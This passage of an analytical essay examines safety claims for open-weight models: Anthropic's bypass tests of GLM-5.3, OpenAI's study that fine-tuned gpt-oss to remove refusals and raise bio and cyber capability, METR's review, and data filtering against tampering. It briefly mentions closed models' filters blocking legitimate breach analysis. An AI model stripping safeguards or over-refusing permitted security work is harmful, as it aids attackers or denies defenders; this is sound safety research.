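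On a third reading, the phrase refers to the lack of guardrails on any downloaded copy. That is true of GLM-5.3, but also of every other open-weight model, even one whose developer had taken far more care. In July, CAISI assessed the predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, yet a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 has no guardrails either. Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals already circulate online. Removing refusals from an open-weight model generally takes few resources.

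| Test | What the testers ran | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exploit attempts | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, presumably with neither blocked | Capability |
| Anthropic's bypass tests | GLM-5.3 against Claude with its safeguards | GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards, and Z.ai's guardrails if they were switched on |
| Irregular's scenarios | The released GLM-5.3 checkpoint | Capability and built-in safeguards |

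The three readings have different remedies. Z.ai could strengthen weak refusals with more training, and it could add better filters if its service lets harmful output through. Neither change would put guardrails on a downloaded copy. Someone who objects to that lack of guardrails is objecting to the release of the weights, at least until developers can make safeguards that are much harder to remove.

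### What the comparison with Claude measures

Let g be GLM-5.3's checkpoint, c Claude's checkpoint, A Anthropic's guardrails and Q₁ the set of attacks. Suppose that the bypass rates describe GLM-5.3 without guardrails. Anthropic then compared H(g, Q₁) with H(A[c], Q₁), and the difference has two parts:

H(g, Q₁) − H(A[c], Q₁) = [H(g, Q₁) − H(c, Q₁)] + [H(c, Q₁) − H(A[c], Q₁)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the second is what Anthropic's guardrails contribute. The comparison gives only their sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacks work 80% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on guarded Claude. If they would work 10% of the time on Claude without guardrails, the weights account for 70 of the 80 points and the guardrails for 10. If they would work 70% of the time, the split is reversed. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth,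 because they can't run Claude's weights without the guardrails.

A criminal can download GLM-5.3, or sign up for Claude and face its safeguards, but probably can't get Mythos Preview at all. Anthropic was therefore right to compare a bare checkpoint with a guarded service when assessing what a malicious user can get today. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts to build an exploit, with one try at getting past the safeguards each time. If GLM-5.3 succeeds as often as in Anthropic's exploit tests whenever its safeguards fail, the attacker gets about 8 to 12 working exploits. The attacker gets none from guarded Claude if attacks on its safeguards always fail. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

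Even for this purpose, the harm rate may be above zero when attacks "did not succeed". If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if 20 all fail, about 14%. The techniques were also simple, and a patient attacker would try others designed for Claude's guardrails.

Without GLM-5.3, an attacker could also use other open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both models are downloadable, so a hosted service's protections can't explain the difference. This comparison is more useful than the one with Claude for judging the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3, although it covers only one skill.

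The comparison with Claude misleads people who use it to judge which company trained its model better. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, anyone who downloaded them would get the model without the filters and account monitoring, so Anthropic's result would not apply to their copy. An integrator choosing between open-weight models can't learn much from the comparison either, since it will have to supply the guardrails whichever model it picks.

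### A like-for-like test

A fair test of the two companies' work would put both models through the same conditions.

| Condition for both models | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No guardrails | Which company trained better refusals? |
| The same guardrails around each | Which model is safer to build a service on? |
| Each developer's own service | Which company runs the safer service? |
| Modification within the same attack budget | Which model's safeguards are harder to remove? |

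The testers would need to use the same harmful requests, judge the answers the same way, and spend equal time adapting their attacks to each target. Anthropic would have to cooperate for every row except the third. It could run the tests itself, or let a government institute run them on Anthropic's servers and publish the rates, without handing over the weights.

Z.ai and Anthropic also scored their results differently, so the two numbers would not be comparable even if both teams had used the same tasks. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives an average "coverage" score that pools what the model achieved over repeated rounds, while Anthropic's 50 of 410 is a count of successful attempts.

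The requests should include legitimate security work, because a service that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their questions set off the models' security filters, so they used an open model instead, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

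### Rivals and defenders

Anthropic and Z.ai compete for the same customers. *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai offered promotions to attract developers while Anthropic was responding to a claim that it had covertly tracked Chinese users. *a year to fix security*, an independent blog post on jyn.dev, says Anthropic has a financial reason to warn people off open models but is right in this case. Findings from CAISI and Irregular give some independent support for the claims about capability, and the lack of refusals in Irregular's tests is consistent with weak built-in safeguards. The finding that the attacks failed on Claude comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

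Z.ai did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about Irregular's results. In August it had presented GLM-5.3 largely as a tool for defence, and it released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Anthropic accepts that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and a small software company that is not a partner could now do similar work by downloading GLM-5.3 for free.

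Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants American companies to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Huang also has a commercial interest, because organisations that run their own models need chips. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. On cybersecurity, Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Saxe wants closed models to be widely available to defenders and American labs to release more open weights, but accepts that attackers will mostly avoid closed models because dedicated teams monitor them.

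This argument is fairly persuasive about finding flaws but less so about fixing them. Owners of old equipment may take months to install a patch, or never do so, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Someone could also accept all of Saxe's case and still agree that GLM-5.3 fails a default-behaviour claim about cyberattacks, because the benefits to defenders are a reason to release the model but don't make it less likely to help an attacker.

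There is little public evidence so far of what attackers have done with GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed later that month. Lambert (2026) then wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise. But successful defence also produces disclosures, and they don't by themselves show which model found the flaws. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because an attacker who runs a downloaded copy leaves no record with Z.ai.

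## gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could turn the model into

The published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro left its weights unchanged, so they don't directly show what others could turn the model into. OpenAI looked for such evidence before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. To try to support a modification claim, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks, then measured how dangerous it had become.

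Both models are fairly easy to run. The larger, with about 117 billion parameters, fits on one data-centre GPU, and the smaller needs as little as 16 GB of memory.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. Some researchers have tried to build refusals that survive retraining, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open question whether any technical safeguard can hinder misuse once people can fine-tune the model.

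OpenAI's study assumes that the refusals will fail. The safety of a release then depends on what the model can do, so the developer should remove the refusals and measure that. An attacker may also train the model to be better at dangerous tasks, so the developer should try this too. If even the resulting model can't do much to help someone cause a catastrophe, it matters less how many people strip the refusals from their copies.

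OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy and limits on severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI can deploy a High model on its own servers if it adds strong enough safeguards. This is hardly an option for open weights, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

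Let C(v) be the dangerous capability of a derivative v, and T the High threshold. OpenAI's modification claim is then:

the maximum of C(v) over all v in Reach(w, B) is < T

OpenAI's claim limits capability, whereas the modification claim defined earlier limits the harm rate H. A derivative could answer every harmful request without contradicting OpenAI's claim, as long as its answers aren't good enough to reach High capability.

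### The attacker and the tests

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assume this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than money to training a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the study's attacker budget. The study therefore covers attackers who have close to enough money to train such a model without starting from gpt-oss, which makes a negative result more informative.

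The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a general science benchmark. They then made one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scores well. Both versions could use a web browser, and the cybersecurity version could also run commands in a terminal.

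OpenAI's framework also tracks a third capability, AI self-improvement. The researchers did not train gpt-oss specifically for it, because the model was not close to the High level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They ran four biology tests of their own.

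| Biology test | What it tests | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and level with the three open models within the margin of error |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, and comparable to Kimi K2 |
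| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts, and slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts, and clearly above the three open models |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored below it on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 also leads on tacit knowledge. The study used a nearly finished checkpoint and the card used the released one, so a difference of about a point isn't surprising. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

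Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The main test was a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. The models also attacked five simulated networks, and none got through any of them unaided.

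The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. The browser didn't help much either. 74% of the time, the model didn't try to use it. Most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

### Comparison with other open models

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models, without significantly advancing them. This claim about marginal risk needs less evidence than the claim about the High threshold, because it only requires that other public models be nearly as good.

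The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage over the three rival models, making it look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rivals, which also had no browser in the main comparison. It did use jailbreak prompts to get past the rivals' refusals on the long-form questions, but they would probably have scored higher with the same training.

The result also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The model might have failed this test if OpenAI had released it a few months earlier.

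### Four claims in one model card

OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build gpt-oss into many different systems. The card still contains versions of all four claims, but OpenAI supports some much better than others.

| What OpenAI writes in the card | Claim | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|---|
| The models are designed to follow its safety policies by default | Default-behaviour | Refusal and jailbreak scores |
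| Even after robust fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | Modification | The worst-case study |
| OpenAI's own API and products have system-level protections, which others may need to replicate | Guarded-deployment, by implication | A few tests of system prompts |
| Developers and businesses will sometimes need extra safeguards, and will make their own decisions about safety | Integrator | No test of a finished product |

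For the default-behaviour claim, OpenAI had a language model judge whether replies broke the company's policies. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, gpt-oss-120b gave acceptable replies 96.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the category. On a newer set of long conversations, designed to be harder, it scored from 69.2%, for non-violent illicit advice, to 96.7%. If t is 5%, the model passes in every category of the first set and fails in most categories of the second.

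The jailbreak scores are higher than the scores for hard conversations without jailbreaks because OpenAI added the jailbreaks to requests from the easier evaluation. For non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b replied acceptably to 97.9% of prompts containing a known jailbreak. A model that withstands known jailbreaks may still fail against new ones.

OpenAI accepts in the card's introduction that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals. Its own researchers cut the refusal rate to nearly 0%, so it would be false to claim that modified models still refuse ordinary forbidden requests, such as requests for advice on fraud. OpenAI's claim about modified models concerns only the High threshold. A reader of the refusal scores and then the sentence about "robust fine-tuning" could easily conclude that the refusals had survived.

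The guarded-deployment claim is the least explicit. OpenAI says that its hosted services have protections that a download lacks, but the card doesn't report how often gpt-oss produces harmful output when a full set of filters and account monitoring is in place. The closest evidence comes from tests in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which acts as a simple guardrail. In one test, the system prompt told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and users tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The model followed the system prompt 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore find it harder to stop jailbreaks of gpt-oss with a system prompt.

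This matters for the integrator claim too, because a system prompt is probably the first safeguard a small company would try. OpenAI gives integrators at least one definite duty: they should filter or summarise the model's raw reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI did not train that reasoning to follow its content policies. The other duties are loosely defined. OpenAI says extra safeguards are necessary "in some contexts" but leaves integrators to work out which contexts and which safeguards.

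### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on the worst-case study before finalising it. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, it published an account of what it had reviewed (METR, 2025).

METR examined an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a retrained o4-mini. OpenAI had not yet run the gpt-oss experiments, so METR reviewed the method. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days.

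METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and reran all the models on the corrected version. It added training material closer to that test and described the attacker's resources more clearly. It also separated refusals from failures due to lack of ability, which is important in a worst-case study because a model that refuses can look incapable. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones.

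The sixth was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models and available safeguards in a "holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them.

OpenAI published the general definition of the threshold T but not the scores it treats as reaching it. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but not how far either model was from High. ProtocolQA probably counted for a lot in OpenAI's conclusion, since METR notes that it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI was also advised to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly,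 but kept it as a unique safety signal. During the review, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, where o3 also falls short of the experts, so the conclusion depends less on a single test.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although METR removed a passage comparing the published study with an earlier draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. DeepSeek had no power to veto the findings Concordia AI published on V4 Pro.

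METR also points out a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up could spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and someone with far less money could then build on them. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case. Wallace and colleagues observe that harmless scientific training may also produce dangerous capabilities. An attacker with $10,000 who starts from a derivative that cost $5 million has, in effect, a budget of just over $5 million.

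### From a failed attempt to an upper bound

OpenAI's researchers built a handful of derivatives, and none reached High. Let v* be the most capable of them. Since v* belongs to Reach(w, B), the most that its score can establish is:

C(v*) ≤ the maximum of C(v) over all v in Reach(w, B)

These test results give a lower bound on the worst case, but the claim that the model stays safe after modification needs an upper bound. In the model card, OpenAI says it designed the biology tests to measure "upper-bound capabilities", then notes that its results on the hacking challenges "likely represent lower bounds". The biology results are lower bounds too.

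The failure is still evidence. Its strength depends on how far v* is from the threshold and how much better a different attacker could do. The claim holds if the distance is larger than the possible improvement.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss appears to have been close to the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to High, and the retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology in July 2025. A modestly better retraining method might therefore have been enough to bring gpt-oss to High. The model was further from the threshold in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged even its best released models to be well below High.

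Most attackers probably would not have done much better at the time. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning software, which is probably better than anything a criminal group has. The company had also trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, which left less room for easy gains. In cybersecurity, the team tried several additional techniques, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve results further.

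But most of the effort went into one kind of training. Progress can level off for one kind of attack while another still works. In Che and colleagues' experiment, prompt attacks recovered very little of the unlearned biology knowledge, but modifying the model recovered most of it.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why an attacker might be able to make the model more dangerous than they did. Their specialist dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, including carrying out real attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did no further pre-training, which might have restored some of the hazardous knowledge OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

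The number of attempts matters as well. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate what more attempts would do, the researchers fitted this formula for the share of challenges solved within k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the model repeating its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is smaller, each extra attempt adds less. On the fitted curve, the success rate on professional-level challenges reaches 75% at 367 attempts, about 30 times as many as in the main test. Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A high score on these challenges would not by itself put a model at High,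 but measured capability can depend heavily on one part of the attack budget, in this case the number of attempts.

A single failure can prove little without further assumptions. Suppose that a share q of all capable teams would succeed in producing a High derivative, and that n teams chosen at random all fail. The 95% upper limit on q is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% for one team and 26% for 10. It takes 59 failures to bring the limit down to 5%. However, OpenAI was not a random team. If it was better at this than nearly all likely attackers, its single failure counts as much as many failures by average teams. The conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's skill, so outsiders have to trust that skill or repeat the work.

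Even a perfect search in August 2025 would not have established what an attacker could turn the model into in later years. The checkpoint stays the same, but Reach(w, B) grows as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Since people can keep the file forever, a modification claim about it should include a date.

The study also covers only two domains, and one of them only in part. OpenAI's category is "Biological and Chemical", but the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. Biological results are a reasonable guide to biological risk, the more severe danger, but indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

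### How OpenAI has qualified its conclusion

OpenAI accepts much of this. In the model card, it calls for testing a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications, a standard a developer can meet, unlike testing every possible derivative. It declined a recommendation to rerun all the tests with stronger supporting software because it expected limited gains. Wallace and colleagues write that their study was not meant to settle the overall risk of the release. The decision to release also drew on other evidence and followed a review by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

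The peer-reviewed version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has a more cautious conclusion than the 2025 version. In the 2025 abstract, the researchers wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the 2026 abstract, they wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

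The new wording fits the evidence better because net new harm depends on what other models already offer, and the researchers had compared gpt-oss directly with other models. Those comparisons were, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss. They kept "worst-case" in the title, though "worst case we could produce" would be more accurate.

### Thresholds and rivals since August 2025

When gpt-oss was released, OpenAI considered all its models well below High in cybersecurity. By the summer of 2026, it had assessed some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

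"Below High" refers to the thresholds in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and those thresholds are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising the framework and has introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI has also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has separate risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which the gpt-oss study covered.

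The open models in the comparison are out of date too. DeepSeek has moved from R1 to V4 Pro, which exceeded human baselines on selected biology benchmarks in Concordia AI's tests. Moonshot AI has followed Kimi K2 with K3. In 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network unaided. GLM-5.3 has since completed some of Irregular's network scenarios, although those tests were different from OpenAI's. It can also find vulnerabilities and build working exploits for some of them, which comes close to the Preparedness Framework's description of High capability in cybersecurity. An open-weight model has now arguably reached the High threshold, which OpenAI found gpt-oss had not.

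Better methods and cheaper computing can only increase what a skilled attacker could make from gpt-oss, so the modification claim is less secure than it was in August 2025. But an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss at hacking, so if the claim is false, the resulting harm would probably be smaller now. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could raise public models to High or Critical without any single release appearing to make much difference.

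## Filtered training data: resistance to modification up to a stated budget

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make models harder to modify by keeping text related to biological threats out of the training data. They then tested how well the models withstood attempts to teach them the missing material. The models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, and they lost little ability elsewhere. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

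### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers that experts had marked as relevant. About 92% of the pre-training documents pass this stage. In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model trained to sort documents, checks the rest and rejects those that seem relevant to biological threats.

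O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter discards every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of pre-training documents and 9.36% of documents in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter is equally strict in pre-training, but in the final stage it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, so it removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

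Even using both filtering stages throughout would add only 0.83% to the computing needed for training. Filtering is also crude. On a varied set of test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but 56% of what it caught was harmless. The researchers preferred catching harmless text to letting dangerous text through.

### Controls and results

For comparison, the team trained a model with the same design on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered data. They trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens by repeating a small part of the filtered data.

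The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark whose fairly harmless questions stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model doesn't see the choices, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

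| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The paper's scores for the same models vary somewhat from place to place. The biology scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the unfiltered model's average on the general tests is 56.0% in one place and about 57.3% in another, so the weak filter's lead on those tests may mean little. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden, but they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the choices were shown, so "ignorance" is a little strong. Practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered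 models by about two points each, which suggests that the filtered models' low scores didn't come from unfamiliarity with the format.

The researchers then trained the models further on biology papers of the kind the filter removes, in four runs of up to 305 million tokens. They also trained models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, in the same way. The filtered models resisted this training far longer. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. This stability is useful to integrators, who often retrain a model for innocent reasons.

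The largest budget tested was 10,000 steps, which may not be the point at which the models' resistance fails. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret this figure as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost performance.

### A claim that others can test

Let C(v) be the score of a derivative v on the biology test, and T the score of the unfiltered model, which later studies use as their threshold. The modification claim is then:

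C(v) < T for every v made from w by further training on such text, within 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens

This claim specifies a harm, a type of modification and an attack budget. OpenAI also considered an attacker in its claim about gpt-oss, but that claim depended on threshold scores that OpenAI did not publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, so another team can repeat the test, and one successful attack run within the budget would refute their claim. They accept that four unsuccessful runs don't prove it.

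Like OpenAI's claim, this one can become false as training methods improve. Even if it stays true, computing may become so cheap that the cost of training on 305 million tokens no longer deters anyone.

### What the budget costs

The original training took about 15,632 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips for 550 billion tokens. If further training runs at the same speed, the whole attack budget comes to:

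15,632 × (305 million ÷ 550 billion) ≈ 8.7 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that is about $35. The attacks reportedly took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. If that covers all four runs, each used about 8.5 GPU-hours, which would cost about $34 at the same price. Maiwald and colleagues allow 10 GPU-hours at $5 each, or $50. If each run took the full 17 hours, it would cost $170 at $5 per GPU-hour.

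A student could afford any of these sums. The attacker OpenAI imagined has at least a million dollars for computing, enough to repeat the $50 run 20,000 times. Computing cost rises roughly in proportion to model size, so training a model ten times larger on the same number of tokens would cost about $500.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They think suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to develop, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That is plausible for truly dangerous material, but nobody has measured it well, and the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues leave open whether data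 is a meaningful bottleneck.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

Earlier researchers mostly tried to make finished models resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested one such method against up to 500 steps of retraining. Later tests by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues showed that the method resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

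Designers often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but Casper and colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art methods withstand only several hundred steps when other people test them. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* should be treated with the same caution, because O'Brien's team designed both the filter and the attacks. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two authors of the review, so its favourable view of filtering isn't independent support. Developers have been slow to report using these methods. Among ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, six have documentation that mentions selecting training data for safety, and none has documentation that mentions tamper-resistant training.

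Newer experiments support the idea that filtering outlasts safeguards added later, but not the size of the advantage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing a filter on whole documents, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing a filter on individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method.

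Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the filtered topic. After document filtering, their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about 1/3,000 of the budget in *Deep Ignorance*, and takes roughly a second of training on one H100. They then added suppression, in which every 50th training step is followed by one that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. This raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which still takes well under a minute.

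These results show that a developer that filters its own data can't assume the 300-million-token figure applies to its model. They don't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller, the subject was different, and the ability to predict medical text is easier to recover than the ability to answer hard questions.

Filtering has worked less well in biological models, which work with proteins or genomes instead of ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover abilities that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, had tried to exclude. Some of the ability was present even without retraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering selectively weakened the models' performance on viruses, but further training on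 mostly public data restored it for less than $80 of computing.

| Study | Largest model | Removed from training | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Resisted up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Recovered for $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion | Medical text | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |
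| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medical text | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens |

Much larger models might be harder to attack. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more training as model size increased, even as a share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size, so it would be risky to extrapolate from either study to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

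### Information from a prompt or a search

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested worked against retraining combined with supplied text.

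They point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a clear paragraph, but less so for a long project that requires finding, comparing and applying many technical papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, so a model trained on filtered data may also search badly, but they know of no direct test in large models. Until there is one, results for a filtered model working alone are weak evidence about what an agent with web access could do.

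### Skills that come from general competence

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Hacking depends heavily on programming and on reasoning about how systems fail, which a model can learn from ordinary code. A developer who removed all of that code would not get a useful coding model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work.

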